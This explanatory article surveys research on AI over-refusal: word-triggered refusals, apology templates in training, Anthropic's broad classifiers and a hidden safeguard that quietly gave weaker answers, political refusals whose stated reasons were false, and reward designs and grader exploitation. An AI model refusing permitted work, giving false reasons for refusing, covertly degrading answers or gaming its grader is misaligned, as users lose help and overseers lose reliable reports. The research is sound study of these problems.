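A high refusal rate on XSTest or OR-Bench suggests that models react to single words, but the prompts also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of single words by changing one word at a time and testing eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In one experiment, adding an irrelevant word about harm to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate in every model. The increase was smallest in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B (10 percentage points), and largest in the largest, Qwen3.5-27B (49 points), so greater size did not fix the problem in this range.

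The 130 prompts in that test were harmful, so refusing them more often is not over-blocking, though all eight models had answered them in at least a fifth of earlier attempts. The experiment shows that a word can change whether a model refuses even when the request stays the same. To test harmless prompts, the researchers took 20 that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added words that had an especially strong effect on the model, mostly sexual terms and slurs. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words.

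In 98.6 percent of those refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request. This makes the refusals easier to understand, since a person might also hesitate over a question that ended in an unexplained slur.

In a more realistic experiment that kept the prompts looking natural, Zhang and colleagues took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little effect on the model changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone did not cause the drop.

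The size of this effect is uncertain because some of the synonyms also changed the request. One language model rated only 61 percent of the rewrites equivalent to the original, and another rated 79 percent equivalent. On the rewrites that both rated equivalent, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. Wording therefore still affects refusals, but by less than the headline range suggests.

The researchers added either a harm word such as "bomb" or a neutral word such as "garden" to the same prompts, then compared the models' internal states just before the first word of the reply. In Qwen3.5-4B, most of the harm words shifted the internal state in nearly the same direction, whatever the prompt was about. Adding each model's own version of this shift to unaltered prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it from prompts with an added harm word undid 41 to 92 percent of the increase in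 refusals. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal state directly.

The researchers then measured how far each of 71,583 words pushed Qwen3.5-4B in that direction. Sexual terms and slurs ranked highest. "Bomb" ranked above 97 percent of words when they added it to prompts the model already refused, but above only 70 percent when they added it to ordinary prompts. The model's sensitivity thus resembles a list of obscene words more than a ranking of dangerous subjects. Rankings for the other models agreed only moderately, although 60 words were in the top 1 percent for all eight models.

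Dependence on wording makes models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the word that named the harm in harmful prompts, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points. The answers became only slightly more harmful, but the models still let some requests through because of their phrasing. The study examined only finished models, so it can't show whether safety training created this sensitivity to wording.

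### The stock apology

Models may learn to refuse harmless requests from their training data, where many examples of safe behaviour begin with a standard apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give the reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether that opening causes these refusals.

They began with models that had no previous safety training, so that earlier refusals could not influence the result. Each model learned from 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with suitable replies. The requests stayed the same in every version, and only the form of the replies changed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by a larger Llama model:

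| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless OKTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Apology alone | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation, then apology | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation alone | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
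| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Training the model on explanations without apologies raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39 to 71 percent. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with apologies declined to explain anything that "could potentially cause harm or damage", while the model trained on explanations alone gave instructions.

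The model also became slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Its compliance rate stayed at 2 percent on AdvBench but rose from 2 to 6 percent on MaliciousInstruct. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, another open model. Its compliance with harmless XSTest requests rose from 49 to 75 percent, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 6 percent on MaliciousInstruct and from 1 to 4 percent on AdvBench. On four tests with disguised or manipulative requests, neither model became less safe on average. Whether a few extra harmful answers are acceptable depends on what they contain, which these percentages don't measure.

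The apology's meaning was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", Llama still answered only 44 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Using 15 different apologies raised the figure to 55 percent. With a fixed opening, the model seems to learn to respond to an alarming word with that phrase and give less weight to the rest of the request.

A further experiment linked the apology to particular words. Each training request contained one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In each version, replies began with an apology only if the request contained a single chosen word from this list, and the other replies contained only an explanation. Kim and Kim then tested the models on 50 harmless questions for each word.

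| Word | Harmless questions answered, no apologies in training | Harmless questions answered, apologies for this word only |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

Compliance fell for the chosen word every time, as the shortcut would predict. The drop for "money" is weaker evidence than it looks, because compliance with money questions also fell to 42 percent in each of the other four versions, where the apologies accompanied a different word. Only the last 6 points, or three questions, are specific to pairing the apologies with "money". The drop for "kill" is also only three questions. The evidence is strongest for "shoot", where the model answered eight fewer questions when the apologies accompanied that word and compliance hardly changed in the other versions.

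These models learned from example replies, not from a sensitivity penalty. But many developers train on such examples before reinforcement learning, and a policy that already apologises in response to certain words will produce many refusals when the reward is applied. If a classifier gives all refusals a low sensitivity score, the penalty will not discourage them.

### Claude Fable 5's broad classifiers

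Anthropic knowingly accepted over-blocking when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company considered the model capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. Separate classifiers checked whether requests involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival model). Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered any flagged request, and the user received a notice.

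The classifiers were deliberately broad. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

That rate includes real attempts at misuse and is measured across all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology or hacking, so it is not a false refusal rate. If real misuse is much rarer than the trigger rate, most of the affected sessions were harmless. The average also doesn't show how often biologists are affected, though their work could trigger the classifiers repeatedly.

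In independent tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score dropped to 55.56 percent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The safeguards must therefore have affected more than a third of the questions, although these are exam questions, not requests for help with a weapon.

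Users normally got an answer from Opus 4.8, so that calculation overstates what they lost. The same article's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, give a better idea of the loss. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

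Another safeguard drew much stronger criticism because users could not see it. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, a policy disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Users who know a request was blocked can rephrase it or ask another model, but if they unknowingly get a deliberately poor answer, they may rely on it or conclude that the idea itself doesn't work.

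Anthropic reversed this decision within two days, telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

The classifiers changed more slowly. Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in detail and asking outside experts for comments. By September, medical and biology questions triggered 85 percent fewer interventions, and some users saw roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

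An 85 percent cut means Anthropic came to regard most of the earlier biology interventions as unnecessary. It does not prove the classifier became more accurate, because raising the threshold would also reduce interventions. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests the new version misses.

According to an Anthropic help page, the company charges for some requests even when a classifier blocks them before the model writes anything. It does this for requests about biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A researcher who asks a harmless question in one of these fields can therefore be charged without getting an answer. Users can, however, turn off the automatic switch to another model, then edit a blocked message and try again.

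### Requests to criticise rulers

Political refusals are harder to justify on safety grounds. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies for such refusals. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked the models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

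On average, the models refused 34 percent of these requests for the restrictive places and 14 percent for the others. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent for the restrictive places and 16 percent for the others, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent and none. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. For Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, some of the rates in the Board's text conflict with those in one of its tables, so the average is safer to rely on than those models' individual results.

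The models' explanations for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against the Turkish president and wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it made the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III. A user who asked only about Turkey would have had no reason to doubt the rule.

The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, so neither the language of the request nor the laws of the user's country can explain the difference. They also switched off the cloud services' extra content filters, so the refusals must have come largely from the models themselves.

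The Oversight Board says its study can't determine what in the models' development caused the refusals, because it examined only the models' outputs. The same refusals could result if developers penalised criticism of certain leaders, if they trained the models to avoid anything that could put people in danger, or if the models read many texts in which criticism of the Thai king appears beside warnings about prison.

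Refusals were unusually common for Taiwan, which has strong protection for free speech, so the models were probably not just repeating each place's laws. A general reluctance to discuss restrictive governments is also an unlikely explanation for the gap, because it would have affected opinion questions too. When asked for a yes or no opinion about a leader or government, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. They refused more than 90 percent of requests to justify or satirise violence, with little difference between the groups.

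A study in *Nature* makes training data a more plausible cause. It found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence answers about China (Fortune, 2026). In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It said in English that people do not generally consider it one, but in Chinese that the answer depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

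But that study compared answers in different languages, whereas the Board counted refusals in English. The study shows that training data can slant a model's answers about a government, but not that training data made Claude refuse to write a flyer. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be a more direct test. If the difference between Thailand and Britain appeared only after safety training, training data alone would be an unlikely cause.

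### When over-blocking is worth the cost

The case for accepting some over-blocking rests on how much worse a miss can be than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm from answering a dangerous request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm than answering when

p > C / (C + H)

If allowing a dangerous request is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any request with more than about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. A ratio that large is defensible for help with a biological weapon, and nearly everyone the operator blocks will then be innocent.

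No classifier can reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in 10,000, since even the better guard models have average calibration errors of more than ten percentage points. An operator who follows the formula may therefore have to block a whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology. The same answer can also help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, so even a perfect classifier might not be able to tell from the text who is asking.

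Anthropic also argues that developing a narrower classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never asked about biology. Users may therefore lose less help in total from a broad classifier that the company narrows later than from a late release. This argument holds only if the company does narrow the classifier, which is why the changes in September matter.

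An operator can also reduce C. Passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 inconveniences users less than a plain refusal, and telling them about the switch lets them look for help elsewhere. For people whose work regularly triggers the classifiers, Anthropic planned trusted access programmes that remove some safeguards for approved cybersecurity and biology organisations. These programmes help large institutions more than students or independent researchers, who may never get approval.

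H should include only the harm that a block prevents. Refusing to repeat information found in any textbook protects nobody. An attacker may also get past a block after many attempts, while an innocent user gives up after the first. Before the launch, Anthropic had outsiders attack its safeguards for more than 1,000 hours, and they found no method that worked in general. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such methods completely.

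The argument does not support most of the over-blocking in this section. A satirical limerick about a king or a harmless tweet in African American English carries no risk comparable to a weapon, so the same formula favours answering unless danger is likely. For a patient with bright red blood after a bowel movement, the argument even favours using the word "rectum", because a vague answer may delay a visit to the doctor and reading the word does the patient no harm.

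## Rewards that judge the whole answer

To choose between a frank medical answer and a refusal, a training program needs an estimate of how much each reply would help the reader, which word lists and toxicity scores don't provide. For example, suppose one reply explains, step by step, how to start a particular car without its key, while another quotes a furious theft victim, swearwords included, and then explains how to report a stolen car. A toxicity classifier gives the first reply a score near 0 because its language is polite, but gives the useful second reply a high score.

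A refusal avoids the penalty whatever the question was. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains no listed word and requires no knowledge of the subject. Learning to repeat that sentence is easier than learning to word a useful answer to each new question in a way that keeps the penalty low. The helpfulness reward is supposed to discourage refusals, but if it rates them almost as highly as answers, the policy loses very little by refusing everything.

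*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers ran into this problem. They had people rate replies to several thousand safety-related prompts and added the ratings to a reward model's training data, where they made up only 1 percent of the total. The resulting policy got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

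### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues replace the overall rating with many small yes/no statements about a reply, which they call propositions. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "contains disallowed content". A language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the reply and judges each proposition separately. The trainer uses the grader's probability of "yes" for each proposition, written φ.

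Mu and colleagues split the policy because they had noticed that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they rate a reply against a long policy. The later *SafePyramid* tests support this, since gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when given one rule at a time.

The type of request determines which propositions count in a reply's favour. If a user asks for criminal advice, the ideal reply briefly apologises and refuses. If a user wants to self-harm, the ideal reply is sympathetic, declines to give methods, and gently encourages the person to seek help. If the question is harmless, the ideal reply answers it fully, and a refusal counts as a fault.

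The total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

where r is the ordinary helpfulness reward and each w is a weight. A program fits the weights to sets of four replies whose correct order is known. For a request that the model should refuse, a set might contain one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a lecture, and one reply with disallowed content. For every pair in which reply a should beat reply b, the loss is

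max(0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a))

This is zero once a leads by at least 1, so the fitting stops pushing the two apart.

One test prompt asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with rules answered, but the model trained on human ratings refused, even after the researchers had corrected the shortage of bad refusals. The weights and scores below are invented to show how the rules separate the two replies. In this example, the helpfulness reward comes from an overcautious reward model that scores the answer only slightly above the refusal.

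| | Weight | Baseball answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a full answer | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Refuses | −2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Contains disallowed content | −4 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Reward from the rules | | 0.82 | −1.95 |
| Helpfulness reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Total reward | | 1.82 | −1.05 |

The answer's lead grows from 0.10 to 2.87, and the loss falls from 0.90 to 0. No row of the table measures whether the reply contains the word "stealing". The real system used 18 numbers for harmless requests, including the probabilities of five overall classes such as "ideal".

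Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4: one trained only for helpfulness, one trained with human safety ratings and one trained with the rules. The table shows results on harmless XSTest questions and on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training | Harmless XSTest questions not refused | Replies to unsafe prompts without unsafe content |
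|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The rules removed nearly all the false refusals, but the rule-trained model wrote unsafe content about 20 times as often as the model trained on human ratings (4.0 against 0.2 percent). These measurements used the same propositions as the training reward, which could have biased them in favor of the rule-trained model. But Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, ranked the models in the same order, rating 98.8 percent of the responses safe for the model trained on human ratings and 95.2 percent for the rule-trained model. In a blind comparison by members of the research team, the model trained on human ratings again wrote unsafe content least often and refused harmless requests most often.

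Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based version because it has the highest F1 score, which here combines safety with avoiding false refusals. F1 doesn't account for how harmful an unsafe reply is or how often people make unsafe requests. If one request in 100 is unsafe and the rates in the table hold, the rule-based model is the better choice unless an unsafe reply is more than about 100 times as bad as a false refusal. XSTest questions are chosen to provoke refusals, so that threshold would be lower for ordinary questions. The rules look like a good choice for a chatbot that explains baseball and medicine, but not for one that could help with a biological weapon.

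Adding the rules to the reward model built from human ratings also cut false refusals by 16 percentage points in a smaller model.

### Safe-completions

Rule-based rewards still depend on deciding in advance whether to answer or refuse a request. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, shifted the judgment from the request to the reply. Their method, safe-completions, allows a direct answer, a partial or high-level answer, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

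Training has two stages. First, a model receives a prompt together with the written policy for its subject, reasons about the policy and answers. The trainers discard unsafe answers, remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. In terms of a sensitivity score s, where 0 means no violation and 1 a severe one, the reward is

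R(x, y) = h(x, y) × (1 − s(x, y))

The helpfulness score h also lies between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem of multiplying negative rewards. It rewards doing what the user asked as well as indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative.

OpenAI's policy at the time allowed broad overviews of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not practical instructions. Suppose a novelist asks how car thieves work. With invented scores, four possible replies would earn these rewards:

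| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Broad overview | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with ideas for researching the novel | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A bare refusal no longer earns a high reward, because a safe reply earns little unless it also helps. However, the reward does not strictly enforce the safety limit. An overview with slightly too much detail might have a helpfulness of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.2, and it would earn 0.76, more than the fully compliant overview. The policy can therefore gain from small violations unless the grader gives them high sensitivity scores.

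To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. A reasoning model graded four replies from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Unsafe replies increased slightly on malicious prompts about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

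Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4 on safe replies only, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so the model could gain a point on malicious prompts just by adding safety advice to its refusals.

The human evaluation is stronger evidence, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model wrote each reply. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they considered 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, beat the older o3 by similar margins, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

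Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

These results don't include a false refusal rate, and some legitimate users don't get the information they need. When GPT-5 received the engineering-style question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, which o3 had answered in full, it withheld the currents and resistances. It recommended professional standards and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit model without numbers. That is far more useful than an apology alone, but a licensed technician who needed the figures would still have to look elsewhere.

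### Later reward designs

Researchers have since tried other ways to combine safety with helpfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that follows safe-completions, but its own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive help.

The grader in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives an unsafe reply zero, a safe reply half a point, and a safe reply that is also as useful as safety allows one point. A safe but useless reply therefore earns half the maximum, whereas OpenAI's method of multiplying the safety and usefulness scores would give it almost nothing. Perhaps for that reason, *SAVeR$^2$* adds a separate reward that deals with over-refusal.

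*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, penalizes the model whenever it refuses a harmless request. In early experiments, this penalty had nearly the same weight as the safety reward, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers then gave safety a much larger weight. Developers who judge the whole answer must still decide how many false refusals they will accept to prevent one unsafe reply.

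A reward that treats the model's private reasoning and its final answer alike may also cause false refusals. A model that learns to avoid all thoughts about danger may refuse before it finds a safe answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore rewards the reasoning for exploring risky interpretations and the final answer for being safe. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, balanced safety and refusals better than the other open models of its class and size that the researchers tested.

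### Training on harmless look-alikes

A penalty on false refusals only works if the training prompts include harmless requests that the model is likely to refuse. Mu and colleagues used about equal numbers of these requests and requests that called for a firm refusal in reinforcement learning. Changing the ratio shifted the balance between safety and avoiding false refusals.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 requests that look dangerous but are harmless, in 44 categories. One language model, the generator, writes each request, drawing on people, places and objects from real toxic prompts. Another, the discriminator, judges whether the request is actually unsafe, and the generator revises it using the discriminator's comments. A request enters the collection only if at least one of several models refuses it and it passes a further check for harmlessness. People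 reviewed the 1,100 requests in the test set.

Each training reply identifies a safe and an unsafe interpretation of the request, answers the safe one in detail, and explains the concerns about the other. The researchers took models with no earlier safety tuning and trained them on 12,000 general examples, either alone or with 1,300 examples from FalseReject. In this table, only direct refusals count as refusals, and partial answers do not count as full compliance.

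| Model and training | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused | Harmless FalseReject requests refused | Harmful Sorry-Bench requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, general examples | 46.7% | 34.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, with FalseReject | 22.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3 8B, general examples | 55.4% | 42.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3 8B, with FalseReject | 35.3% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, reasoning examples | 1.7% | 2.7% | 67.1% |
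| Llama-3 8B, reasoning with FalseReject | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

For the ordinary models, false refusals fell sharply and harmful compliance did not rise. The reasoning model initially refused almost nothing, and the new examples made it much safer. Zhang and colleagues also found the trained models no easier to manipulate with three known attack methods.

The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because a partial answer counts as a success on both harmless and harmful requests. A model that gave every request the same careful partial answer would score 0 percent in all three columns without telling the two kinds apart. The training replies encourage such answers. The ordinary models also improved much less on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test, so part of the gain came from familiarity with how the FalseReject requests were written.

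*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of harmless XSTest questions that a model answers in full. It compares ordinary safety training on example replies with a method that teaches a "helpful yet safe role". Llama-3.1-8B answered 30 percent in full after ordinary training and 54 percent after the new method. Gemma-2-2B went from 24.4 to 42 percent, but the share hardly changed for one of the other models. Even with the new method, Llama failed to answer almost half the questions fully, whereas the original models had answered most harmless questions before either kind of safety training.

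### What OpenAI now wants its models to do

The quality of a grader's judgments is limited by the policy it applies. OpenAI publishes its general policy for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

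For sensitive subjects, OpenAI's Model Spec combines a few firm limits with many adjustable defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Users and developers can change most other rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The model should approach questions objectively by default but can take a side when asked.

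In February 2025, OpenAI said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm. That principle probably still holds, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the overall philosophy similar.

The new text is also relevant to requests like the angry message to a noisy neighbour. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. A model that followed this guidance could suggest a calmer version, but it would not replace the message with a remark that neighbours should respect each other without telling the user.

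The Spec's position on political satire is less clear. It allows the model to take a side when a user asks it to, as in a request for a limerick against a king. But Mowshowitz notes that the section on the highest-level rules now emphasizes violations of applicable law more, and insulting the king is a crime in Thailand. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is evidence of the company's aims, not of how ChatGPT will answer.

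### Grader mistakes

The main objection to these rewards is that the scorer, though more sophisticated than the crude one it replaces, still makes mistakes. Mu and colleagues checked graders of four sizes against their own labels. On average, the largest judged 93.6 percent of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8 percent. The largest was right only 82.9 percent of the time about whether a reply fully answered the request.

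These mistakes affected the trained policy. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests. A developer who uses a smaller grader to save money may not see this problem in the safety results.

A policy can also learn to exploit its grader, as happened when GPT-4o-mini was the grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment on medical questions. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* uses the same model to judge both safety and helpfulness. With safe-completions, a policy could exploit the credit for indirect help by ending every refusal with a list of generic offers, which a grader might accept as constructive even though no user wants them.

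Developers can use a stronger grader and have people check the results. The reviewers' preference for safe-completions is somewhat reassuring, since they had no part in the reward and would have little reason to favour empty offers. But that preference applies only to the models they saw, and longer training could still widen the gap between the grader's scores and the reviewers' judgments.

### The cost of grading and the loss of a readable rule

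Grading whole answers takes much more computation than looking up words. In the rule-based system, the grader judges 13 to 18 propositions per reply, depending on the type of request. A million training replies would need at least 13 million judgments, and the grader that worked well was about the size of GPT-4.

However, the grader is needed only during training, and it replaces a good deal of human work. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand, whereas their comparison with human ratings required people to rate four replies to each of nearly 6,000 prompts. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

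Another objection is that a grader's rule is harder to read than a word list and can't be corrected by deleting an entry. Rule-based rewards at least let an engineer see which proposition lowered a reply's score, rewrite the grader's instructions for it and refit the weights. But the engineer still can't see how the language model judges each proposition, and the policy must be retrained before the change reaches users.

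OpenAI's rules show why it matters that rules are readable. In 2024, a firm refusal had to contain only the refusal, and encouraging the user to seek professional help counted as a fault. A year later, safe-completions rewarded refusals for offering alternatives. Anyone who read the published list of propositions could see that the older system discouraged such help. If that preference had existed only in thousands of human ratings, someone would have had to infer it from the model's behaviour.

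Safe-completions are harder to inspect because they reduce a policy to one score for safety and one for helpfulness. The public Model Spec only partly makes up for this. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A novelist who asks how car thieves work can learn from the Spec that OpenAI wants its models to be helpful and avoid harm, but not how much detail a grader will accept.
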